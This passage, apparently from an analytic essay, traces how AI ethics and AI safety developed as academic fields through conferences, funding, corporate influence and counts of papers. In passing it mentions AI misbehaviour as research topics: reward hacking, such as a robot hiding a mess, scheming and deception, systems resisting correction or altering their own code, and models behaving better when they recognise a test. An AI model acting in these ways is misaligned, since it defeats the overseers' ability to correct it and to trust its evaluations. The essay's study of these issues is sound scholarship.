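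The auditors checked the software against a rule of thumb from American employment law, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. If half of male applicants pass, for example, at least 40 percent of female applicants should pass. The software met this standard, and Pymetrics later advertised it as "independently audited". Young and colleagues objected that the company had in effect chosen the definition of fairness it had to meet. The reviewers probably could not see the problem, because the conference hid authors' names from them and did not yet require full disclosure of funding at the review stage.

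Young and colleagues do not show that the audit's numbers were wrong, and they accept that independent auditors might have reached the same result. Although the audit paper disclosed the arrangement, they doubt that anyone would have submitted it if the software had failed, and they cite reviews in medicine which found that studies tend to favour the companies that pay for them. One case cannot establish that pattern for AI ethics, but it does show a difficulty that disclosure alone cannot remove, because auditors often need a company's permission to see its code.

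The conference's organizers had similar ties. Young and colleagues counted at least nine steering committee members who worked for technology firms such as Google, IBM and Microsoft, but found nobody from a civil rights or activist group on the executive committee. Wilson sat on the executive committee when the conference accepted his paper. Young and colleagues also cite *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022), which examined how the field's papers treat justice and power, as evidence that the field neglects the people most affected.

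FAccT published both of these critiques in the same year, along with Gansky and McDonald's *CounterFAccTual* (2022), which argued that the conference undermines its own principles. This may be evidence that companies do not control what FAccT publishes. Young and colleagues reply that critics who publish there also lend credibility to the industry's papers. If so, both accepting and rejecting critics would count against the conference, and its committees and funding rules are better evidence of company control than its list of papers.

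Some of those rules have changed. Since 2022 authors have disclosed their funding in more detail. The executive committee also commissioned a review of sponsorship, *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023). In its *Sponsorship Policy*, FAccT now admits that outside money raises concerns about independence, but defends it as a way to keep the conference affordable. As of August 2023, the review's recommendations still needed the steering committee's approval, according to FAccT.

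### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Young and colleagues thought an event at Google had shown corporate influence more plainly. After *Gender Shades*, Gebru became co-leader of Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 she, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. They warned that such models use a great deal of energy, repeat prejudices from the internet and write fluently without understanding. Google was building such models itself.

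Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for doing so and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. In December 2020 the company told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper did not meet the company's standards and ignored relevant research. FAccT's reviewers accepted it, and it appeared in March 2021. By then Google had dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, accusing her of breaking its rules on confidential files.

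Gebru and Google still disagree about whether she resigned, but neither disputes that her managers could decide whether employees put their names on a paper critical of the company's technology. The cryptographers who argued with the NSA worked for universities and could refuse its requests without losing their jobs. Gebru had no such protection, although she was one of the best-known people in her field. She later started an independent institute with money from charitable foundations, which would have been much harder for a less famous researcher.

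Inside Higher Ed described a statement in which some of her supporters urged universities to refuse Google's money until the company accepted outside standards of research integrity. The statement also asked conferences not to review papers that corporate lawyers had edited. VentureBeat reported in March 2021 that FAccT had suspended Google's sponsorship for that year. DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, remained a sponsor.

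Companies do sometimes publish criticism of their own products, and *Stochastic Parrots* became known because Google's response was unusual. The dispute is better evidence of who decides when managers want to block a paper than of how often they block one. Researchers who expect trouble may also avoid certain subjects, which a list of rejected papers would not show.

### What machine learning conferences adopted

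Machine learning conferences meanwhile added ethical questions to their rules. In 2018 a group led by the computer scientist Brent Hecht proposed that referees expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, and recruited ethics reviewers to examine papers that referees flagged. The following year it replaced the statement with a checklist that asked about impact and other matters, such as whether others could reproduce the results. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, later required impact statements too, but offered authors a standard sentence to use if they saw nothing that needed discussion.

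This was quick progress for a new field. Six years after the Montreal workshop, its concerns had become part of the rules of the conference that hosted it, whereas computer scientists had waited decades before asking universities to change their standards. But the conference conceded little. The checklist covers the effects of an author's own paper, but not who chose the problem or whether anyone should build the system, and authors can complete it without reading any research on ethics.

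Social scientists' methods have gained less acceptance among technical researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. Nearly all thought studies of people were valuable, but technical researchers tended to value them less than others did and worked less often with people from other disciplines. Most respondents came through a conference meant to bring the two communities together, so researchers who never attend such meetings may value these studies even less.

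### The field in 2025 and 2026

The field is growing fast, as measured by the paper counts in FAccT's reports on its review process (FAccT, 2025; FAccT, 2026).

| Year | Papers submitted | Papers accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 725 | About 175 | 24% |
| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 27% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33% |

The higher acceptance rate in 2026 is partly due to a new rule that let authors revise promising papers, and 216 of the 325 accepted papers got in that way. Meanwhile, the number of reviewers fell from almost 700 to 640. Of the papers accepted in 2026, 115 were mainly about how to evaluate AI systems and only 32 about how to develop and deploy them. There may be few papers on development and deployment partly because researchers can now send new fairness algorithms to NeurIPS.

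The community is still concentrated in rich Western countries. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) recommended requiring authors to report where the people in their data come from.

Universities employ many of these researchers, but seldom in departments dedicated to the field. When the first conference opened, Barocas was an assistant professor at Cornell and Friedler at Haverford College, and Chouldechova worked at Carnegie Mellon's college of information systems and public policy. The chairs of the 2025 conference came from computer science, philosophy and law, and from both universities and industry. Those at universities can win tenure and supervise students, but their colleagues judge them as computer scientists, philosophers or lawyers, so the field only partly meets Hambrick and Chen's test.

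Governments have created some outside demand. Since 2023 New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, which compares groups' selection rates much as the Pymetrics audit did. In theory this law gives auditors steady work, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found only 18 published audits. Employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke it.

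The US federal government has turned against much of this work. In 2019 the National Science Foundation and Amazon each promised about $10 million for research on fairness in AI. In January 2025 President Trump ordered that AI systems be free from "engineered social agendas", and that April the foundation began cancelling grants connected with diversity and misinformation. In July he told federal agencies not to buy language models that promote what he called "woke" ideas. The politics that Laufer and colleagues found among their respondents make it easier to portray the field as partisan, but many of its results, such as the formula for false positives, do not depend on politics.

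The 21 percent rise in submissions to FAccT after these orders is weak evidence that the field is safe, because researchers often write up projects that earlier grants paid for, and many of them work outside the United States. A loss of funding would show up first as fewer new doctoral students. Companies are an uncertain alternative source of funding, since in 2023 Microsoft closed one of its ethics teams and Meta broke up its responsible AI group.

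Machine learning researchers have absorbed the part of the field that most resembled their own work. They publish formal definitions of fairness at their main conferences, and a student can study the subject without attending FAccT. The work on law, power and the experience of affected people has stayed more separate. Its main outlets are FAccT and a second conference on AI, ethics and society, which also began in 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, counted 937 papers from FAccT and 833 from the second conference by July 2025.

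Like computer security researchers, researchers in AI ethics and fairness have their own conferences but mostly work in older departments. Companies usually want to know how an intruder could break into their systems, but they may not want to hear from ethics researchers that they should not have built those systems.

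## AI safety and its standing among machine learning researchers

Fairness researchers studied programs that courts and employers were already using, while the first people to work on AI safety worried about machines that nobody had built. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly efficient machines might come to dominate people. Few computer scientists took it up as research. In the 2000s, a few philosophers and the members of some online forums discussed it most.

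### From online forums to machine learning

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer without a university post, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that a machine able to improve its own design might quickly become far more capable than people, who could then lose control of it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example in a 2003 paper. A very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might turn everything it can reach into paperclips, including things people need, without any hostility toward people.

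According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers joined the field because of Yudkowsky's writings, which include a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. This background did not impress academics, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that most of them dismissed the community as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to what people feel when a stranger tries to recruit them to a religion. Edinburgh's anatomists had made a similar complaint about Combe.

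MIRI's staff took an interest in how outsiders gain acceptance. Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, conducted the 2014 interview with Frickel, which appeared on MIRI's website. He asked who outside sociology might use research on intellectual movements. Frickel said the obvious users were experts who wanted to change the direction of their field, and he described his theory as something like a recipe, still under development, for organizing them. Neither man mentioned AI. We can't tell how much the conversation influenced anyone, but what AI safety researchers did next fits Frickel and Gross's advice to frame ideas around the concerns of people already in a field.

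A founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. In this account, they wanted to make their subject respectable by widening it to include problems such as self-driving car crashes.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in 2016. Its six authors, including Dario Amodei, worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They described five problems that machine learning researchers could start studying right away, and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot.

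| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess, because it earns its reward when it sees none |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone with the sweet wrappers, because it can't ask a person about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try out new ways of mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
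| Robustness to distributional shift | Use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller connect three of these problems to the older worries. The vase is a small version of the paperclip story. Reward hacking resembles Yudkowsky's scenarios of machines that pursue their goals by deceiving people. Scalable oversight is the everyday form of the harder question of how to supervise a machine more intelligent than its supervisor.

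This translation was an example of what Hambrick and Chen call emulation. It let a student study reward hacking in a simple video game without having any opinion about human extinction. Referees could judge the results by their usual standards, as they could with formal definitions of fairness.

Widening the term also had the drawback they would expect, because it no longer identified the people who had adopted it. The British institute's other research director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher, a term people had popularized to resist the dilution of "AI safety". Others in the community began to use "alignment" for the problem of giving a very capable system the right goals. According to the same post, a researcher recently said they worked on alignment and not on "that crazy safety stuff", the opposite of what the same person might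 have said five years earlier.

### Companies, donors and government institutes

AI companies gave many AI safety researchers their first good jobs. Transformer reports that from the early 2010s, firms such as DeepMind offered them more resources and prestige than universities could, and the freedom to choose their subjects. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well protected from commercial pressure. Other researchers founded non-profits, including Redwood Research and Apollo Research, to work quickly without having to sell anything.

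The non-profits depend largely on donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the causes where money will do the most good. Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so the magazine had little to gain from its criticism of this circle. Relying on a few rich donors is risky. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the field through his Future Fund, which closed within a year when his exchange went bankrupt.

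In a study that Wang draws on, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group of people who share both values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members meet and recruit through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. A typical recruit might read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a student group, join a forum, choose a career on its advice and end up building language models at a company. Frickel and Gross consider such places of sustained contact very important, but most of these are outside universities. The study describes people who joined because they feared catastrophe, so it is a less reliable guide to the many machine learning researchers who have since taken up the same problems.

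Governments became involved in 2023. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November and set up an institute to test advanced models, and the United States soon created its own. In 2025, both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain replaced it with "security", and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The former research director thinks political attacks contributed to changes like these, since the Trump administration and some technology interests had come to treat "AI safety" as a left-wing cause.

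### Posts and students

Some AI safety researchers hold the kind of university posts that count toward Hambrick and Chen's test. Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist, founded a center at Berkeley in 2016 for research on AI that is compatible with human interests. Krueger is a professor in Montreal, and Saphra was due to become one at Boston University. Atoosa Kasirzadeh belongs to the philosophy department and a department of software and society at Carnegie Mellon.

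All of them gained entry through an older subject. A computer science department can give an AI safety researcher tenure and a vote on colleagues' promotion, but those colleagues will judge the work as computer science. The field resembles computer security and AI ethics in this respect. A few names are not enough to tell whether "many" universities now make such appointments, as the test requires. Finding out would mean counting posts department by department.

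Interest among students has grown quickly. Saphra told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that universities have no shortage of students. But much of the training takes place outside universities. The best-known program, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. MATS can prepare people for jobs at companies and non-profits, but universities normally still expect professors to have a doctorate. Universities also have trouble competing on pay, since the average stipend for a computer science doctoral student is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

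### What machine learning conferences publish

Conference papers provide better numbers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by their main concern, using their titles and abstracts. A second reading kept a paper under "safety" only if safety was at least as important as its other goals. Safety was defined narrowly as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

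| Year | Papers on AI safety | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

By 2025, AI safety had just overtaken AI ethics, which had kept a fairly steady share over these years and had 1,213 papers in 2025. About 97 percent of the safety papers appeared at ordinary machine learning and natural language processing conferences, so many must have been accepted by referees who had never read online forums about human extinction.

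The exact numbers depend on the language model's judgement. When Silva repeated the work with a second model, the two models agreed on 98 percent of first-round decisions about which papers to keep. After allowing for chance, they agreed much less on whether safety was a main goal. But the steep rise appears in both rounds, and small classification errors could not produce a 38-fold increase.

The papers cover a limited part of what worried the founders. Three topics make up 72 percent of them:

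- **Interpretability** (761 papers) means working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.
- **Red-teaming** (422 papers) means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults.
- **Alignment training** (398 papers) means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological weapons, scheming and deception, control of uncooperative systems, or tests for dangerous capabilities. These are the risks that supporters of the field mention most in public. Almost 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, and about 1 percent studied people.

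One explanation is that machine learning conferences accept safety research when it looks like machine learning. Another is that people who study scheming and control mostly work at companies and non-profits and don't submit their papers. Silva's method also gave each paper a single main topic, so a study that looks for deception inside a model may count as interpretability. The count of 28 papers therefore underestimates how much research exists on these risks, but it shows how little of it machine learning referees have accepted as research on those risks. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a post based on 323 dated events between 2005 and June 2026, describes a similar pattern, in which a few research directions merged into the mainstream and others faded out.

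### Why many safety researchers avoid academic venues

In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. To compare the field with AI ethics, they took the ethics papers from two conferences but had to collect many of the safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. Neighboring subjects do have conferences, including one on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the safety and ethics communities together, published the proceedings of its second conference in 2026.

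Some researchers think academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Hilton pointed out that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. Many researchers post their findings on LessWrong, a forum popular with Yudkowsky's readers, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

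Krueger has been less sympathetic. In a 2023 LessWrong post, he listed the reasons that researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Only the last reason has much to do with speed. He also warned that some claims on LessWrong led established academics to conclude that its members were confident because they knew so little.

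A group of researchers is now setting up a journal called *Alignment*. Their first announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, promised fast reviews by paid, named referees, who would also write a summary of each paper. Software would do some of the routine work. A later post with the same main title criticizes academic venues, which can be slow and opaque, and forums, which lack depth and give outsiders no clear sign of which work is good. *The Alignment Journal* describes a board of eight senior editors at launch, who control all scholarly decisions.

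The journal could help researchers seeking tenure, because tenure committees can count refereed articles but have little idea how to evaluate forum posts. It will only help if people outside the community trust the referees. Conservation biologists had the support of famous ecologists when they started their journal. Artificial life researchers have published theirs for three decades without gaining many academic jobs.

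### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller measured how rarely people in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on either subject at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then traced who had written papers with whom. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups, far more than chance would produce. The links between the groups were fragile, because 5 percent of papers supplied more than 85 percent of them. However, 51 percent of researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. The published percentages fit together exactly if, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between safety researchers, 36 between ethics researchers and 17 between the two groups. That breakdown has no separate category for researchers who used both vocabularies.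 The study is therefore good evidence of a divide between researchers who are clearly in safety and those who are clearly in ethics, but weaker evidence that most researchers are clearly in one or the other.

The groups disagree partly about priorities. Critics of AI safety argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. In 2023, when Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, about Gebru's warnings, he said that machines becoming much smarter than people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. His ranking is hard to dispute if the chance of extinction is even moderately high, but the two sides disagree about that chance. Engineers also complain that they often can't turn AI ethicists' demands for justice into changes to a model.

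Silva makes the sharper criticism that researchers decide what counts as a catastrophe by asking whose harm is at stake, and connects this to the history of eugenics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in their abstracts and none named Black communities. Part of this result follows from the definitions, because the language model had instructions to classify most work on social bias as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and adds a check that doesn't depend on the classification. Among 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm as a matter of safety.

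The most telling examples in Silva's study concern safety methods themselves. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, worked badly for groups such as speakers of African American English. The papers presented these findings as ethics rather than safety. But an engineer who learned that a brake failed more often for some drivers would call it a safety problem, and a language filter seems no different.

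Some researchers have responded to such criticism. Bo and colleagues describe how AI safety widened to include technical work on governance and the study of whole systems, including their users. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and they recommend cooperating on these problems while leaving deeper moral disagreements open. This seems realistic, since people who disagree about the far future can still check the same model for hidden faults.

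### Four views of what AI safety is

These quarrels depend on what "safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define it most broadly, counting a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They note that many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but don't act on it. People often treat research on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

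Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be the most useful to have. They argue that the wide one would let funders and governments compare all efforts to reduce harm on their merits, without first dividing them into two camps. They also want researchers on social harms to take part whenever politicians discuss AI safety. Adopting their definition would remove an arbitrary division, but it would weaken what Hambrick and Chen call differentiation. A field that covers every harm from AI includes parts of law, economics and computer security, and a dean could reasonably ask why one group of specialists should be responsible for all of it. People who care mainly about extinction would probably also invent a new name for their subject, as they did with "existential safety".

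*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) presents AI safety as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, like earlier work on aircraft and medicines. It reviews 383 papers selected from two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as a system resisting correction or altering its own code. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that a focus on extinction drives away engineers who want safe systems but don't fear that AI will cause extinction.

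Their review shows that much safety research doesn't depend on Yudkowsky or Bostrom, but it can't show that the people who call themselves the AI safety community came from engineering. The search terms included "robust", a word that machine learning researchers use for many purposes, and the review left out LessWrong and similar forums. The search also ended in November 2023, just before the large increase that Silva found.

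A third group defines the field by catastrophic risk. AI companies publish plans for what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Silva notes that these plans mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Of the companies Silva discusses, only NVIDIA and Cohere included discrimination. The *International AI Safety Report*, which many governments support, uses the broader categories of malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The narrow definition gives the field a clear subject that few others study. It also makes the field's standing depend on whether other scientists believe the risks are real.

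Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, borrow the term "concept creep" from psychology, where it describes how words for harm come to cover more cases, including milder ones. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated aggression among children and now includes adults who exclude a colleague. In safety engineering, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has spread outward to social injustice and human extinction, and downward to milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. They think this expansion has both benefits and drawbacks.

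A few examples show how much the choice matters:

| Is it a matter of AI safety? | A hiring program favours men | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | A very capable system escapes human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of all harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Traditional safety engineering | No | Yes | Only since the concept widened |
| Catastrophic risk | No | No | Yes |

Fearnley and Habli's account fits how engineers use the word "safety", but the AI safety community has a different history. According to the former research director, its members started with concerns about extinction and added car crashes around 2015 to gain acceptance. Two groups working on different problems came to use the same word, and neither had simply stretched the other's meaning.

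Wang thinks the vagueness of "safety" can be useful. He considers safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on exactly what it means. He compares a 2022 White House document, which treated discrimination as a safety issue, with a California bill about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet either document's standard without meeting the other's.

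*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology meeting in August 2026, applies a similar idea to the researchers. It describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people, money and prestige. The evidence comes from safety experiments, networks of collaborators and job advertisements. In the networks, people with mixed careers connect the academic and commercial worlds. The paper argues that the field's contradictions are productive and not a sign of immaturity. Li Vigni said much the same about complexity science, and the argument has the same weakness here. It explains why the arrangement is convenient for the field's members, but they could still produce unreliable research.

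### The case for separate standards and the case for integration

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, gives the most careful argument that AI safety needs its own standards. Machine learning researchers usually try to show that a system can do something, and they report its average performance. Safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even in rare cases or when someone is trying to make it fail. A score of 99.9 percent is excellent by the usual machine learning standard, but a safety researcher mainly needs to know what happened in the other 0.1 percent.

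Arithmetic supports Navaie's point. If a system fails a share p of independent tests, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand times. American aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and testing for that rate in the same way would take about three billion hours. Navaie mentions the aviation figure only as an analogy, because nobody has comparable data for AI. The calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real use, and they don't if a model can recognize a test and behave better during it.

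Navaie proposes eight principles for such research, including independent verification. In a trial of these principles on ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small and one person coded it, but the result is still uncomfortable for researchers who ask others to take rare failures seriously.

Navaie's reasoning supports higher standards better than it supports separation. The standards come from aviation, medicine and nuclear power, which are established disciplines, and computer security researchers have long known that a failed attack doesn't prove a system safe. AI safety researchers could adopt these standards and still publish at machine learning conferences.

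People who favour closer ties with other academics warn against talking only to friends. Transformer describes a community in which researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few cities and sometimes with one another. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't take part in the usual conferences. Another group of scientists compared research on scheming AI with attempts to teach apes language 50 years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language tended to see it. They warned that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may likewise read too much into a model's behaviour.

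These critics wanted more rigorous research on scheming because they took the risk seriously. Their comparison is a good reason to seek hostile referees, but a new journal run by sympathetic experts may struggle to find them. Machine learning conferences don't reliably provide them either. Overworked referees increasingly let chatbots write their reviews, a practice one leading conference has condemned.

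### Laws, companies and access to models

AI safety has more outside demand than artificial life or SETI ever had. In 2024, California's governor vetoed the bill that Wang discussed, but in 2025 California and New York adopted narrower laws on the most powerful models. In Europe, a code of practice sets out how companies can meet their legal duties for general-purpose models. Navaie compares the eight principles with this code, a framework from the American standards agency, and an international standard for managing AI.

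These rules create work for people who can assess a model and document the results. But they apply mainly to companies, which can meet them with their own employees or a consultant. The accreditation rule that helped strategic management, by contrast, required business schools themselves to teach the subject. These laws don't require computer science departments to hire professors of AI safety.

Companies also control much of what outsiders can study. Transformer estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI, said that academic computer science is not organized to support work on that scale. A professor may be able to query the best models, but only their developers can look inside them. Krueger said that many researchers feel they must join a company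 to work on the strongest systems. However, Transformer points out that access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

A researcher who joins a company may lose some control over what to publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of communications, policy and legal staff who reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there told the magazine that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Both accounts concern one company, and the employee who described the reviews was anonymous, but the accounts fit what happened to Gebru at Google.

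Scholars in neighboring fields have noticed the companies' influence over the subject. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) warn human-computer interaction researchers against legitimizing corporate accounts of safety and ask them to put accountability, equity and justice first. University researchers can follow this advice when they choose their questions, but they will still often need a company's permission to test the answers on its newest model.

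## What the cases share and where they differ

Companies and governments increasingly want the results of AI safety research, but no university has to teach the subject. Earlier fields had different combinations of customers, money and critics. The table below compares AI safety with the eight precedents, which take up ten rows because SETI, astrobiology, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology each have their own. Separate columns cover outside demand for a field's knowledge and demand for courses in it from students, employers or accrediting bodies. A question mark indicates an entry that someone could reasonably dispute.

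| Field | Founders' status | Main funder | Outside demand | Teaching demand | Stance toward neighbours | Agreed standard of success | Publicity before results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | High | Defence agencies, universities | Strong | Strong | Met mathematicians' standards, later asked for its own | Partly | No | Separate field |
| Computer security | Mixed | Defence agencies | Strong | Strong, but late | Joined computer science | Partly | No? | Accepted within computer science |
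| Conservation biology | High? | Charities, government | Strong | Some? | Recruited ecologists, criticized wildlife managers | Partly | Little | Separate field, often in shared departments |
| Complexity science | Very high | Government, foundations, a bank | Weak? | Very little | Tried to teach specialists their own subjects | No | Yes | Methods absorbed, name marginal |
| Artificial life | Low | Members' own departments | None | None | Made bold claims about biology | No | Yes | Marginal |
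| Astrobiology | High | NASA | Strong? | Little | Let members stay in their disciplines | Yes, borrowed from them | Yes? | Accepted, with few posts of its own? |
| SETI | High | NASA, then donors | None? | None | Sought endorsements | Only for a detection | Yes | Marginal |
| Cryonics | Low | Customers, donors | None? | None | Polite, then hostile? | Clear but distant | Yes | Marginal |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Low | Donors | None | None | Critical of chemists | Clear but distant | Yes | Marginal, and lost its name |
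| AI ethics and fairness | Mixed | Companies, foundations, government | Some | Some? | Met machine learning standards while criticizing them | Partly | No | Formal work absorbed, the rest partly separate |
| AI safety | Low, later high? | Companies, a few donors | Growing? | Keen students, no requirement | Aloof, then closer | Partly | Yes | Undecided |

Soulé had only an adjunct post when he helped found the Society for Conservation Biology, so the entry "high" for conservation biology depends on supporters such as Wilson and Ehrlich. AI safety began with writers and philosophers whom most computer scientists ignored, and well-known professors such as Russell joined later. Someone who dates the field from when machine learning researchers took it up would enter "high" from the start.

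The entries on demand are the hardest to defend. A sponsor counts as a source of demand in the table if it would have trouble doing its own work without the field. NASA paid for both astrobiology and SETI, but only astrobiology meets this test. NASA needs advice on which Martian rocks to examine for signs of life, whereas no agency had a task that depended on listening for signals. NASA could also explore Mars without asking about life, though, so the rating of "strong" is generous. Citicorp wanted better forecasts from complexity scientists, but it was a single bank. Cryonics customers pay for storage rather than research. AI companies and regulators need people who can assess models, although companies can often meet this need with their own staff.

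The entries for teaching are also doubtful in two rows. Universities offer courses in conservation biology, but no accrediting body requires them, and some of the students would otherwise have enrolled in wildlife management. Accredited American computing degrees must cover ethical issues, but a department can do this with a few lectures by its existing staff.

Hackers courted journalists, but they usually had a working break-in to show them. Astrobiology's "yes" for early publicity is weaker than that of cryonics because the announcement about the Martian meteorite came after decades of research in exobiology. The cryonicists' stance has a question mark because the evidence for which side turned hostile first comes mostly from Darwin's account. Astrobiology researchers have grants and respect but hold their posts as geologists, chemists or astronomers. By Hambrick and Chen's test, their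 field is closer to AI ethics than to computer science.

### Famous founders and declared missions

Complexity science and SETI had some of the most distinguished supporters of any field in the table, and neither became a separate field. Frickel and Gross's proposition about high-status intellectuals concerns whether a movement emerges, and both of these did, so the two cases don't refute it. Their leaders' fame got them meetings with senators, bankers and agency heads, and helped them win early grants. But a department head with a post to fill usually needs someone to teach an existing course, even when a candidate has a letter from a Nobel laureate.

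Some fields have also done well without famous founders. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker, who calls the first American bioethicists an "oddball collection" of intellectuals from the margins. They still took over much of medical ethics from doctors, who had far more prestige.

Conservation biology is the best test of whether a declared mission hurts a field. Its founders published their value judgements from the start, and it has done better than complexity science or artificial life, which had no cause to promote. Computer security researchers also have a mission, to keep intruders out, but hardly anyone remarks on it because their employers share it. A mission seems to cause trouble mainly when people with power over the field oppose it, as the Trump administration has opposed much of the work on fairness in AI.

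*Regime and Sociology* (Duller, 2021) mentions an extreme case of a discipline relying too heavily on the state. Sociologists in Scandinavia worked closely with welfare-state institutions, which gave them money and a role. Their usefulness to one government did not protect Danish sociologists in the 1980s, when a neoconservative successor shut the discipline down completely and rebuilt it along its own ideological lines.

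A mission may still do damage that the table cannot show, such as the preference for bad news that Kareiva saw in conservation journals.

### What emulation costs

Machine learning referees have accepted work in both AI ethics and AI safety much more readily when it closely resembles their own. This may suggest, but does not establish, that newcomers who adopt an established field's methods gain acceptance by abandoning their original questions.

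The history of computer science suggests that this harm can be temporary. At first, Purdue's computer science students had to pass mathematicians' exams, but after seven years the department had its own budget and could hire and promote people whose work mathematicians did not value. Eleven years after the Montreal workshop, researchers in AI ethics still depended on computer scientists, philosophers or lawyers for tenure. Emulation probably does less harm to a field that gains control of some posts while people who care about its original questions are still there to fill them.

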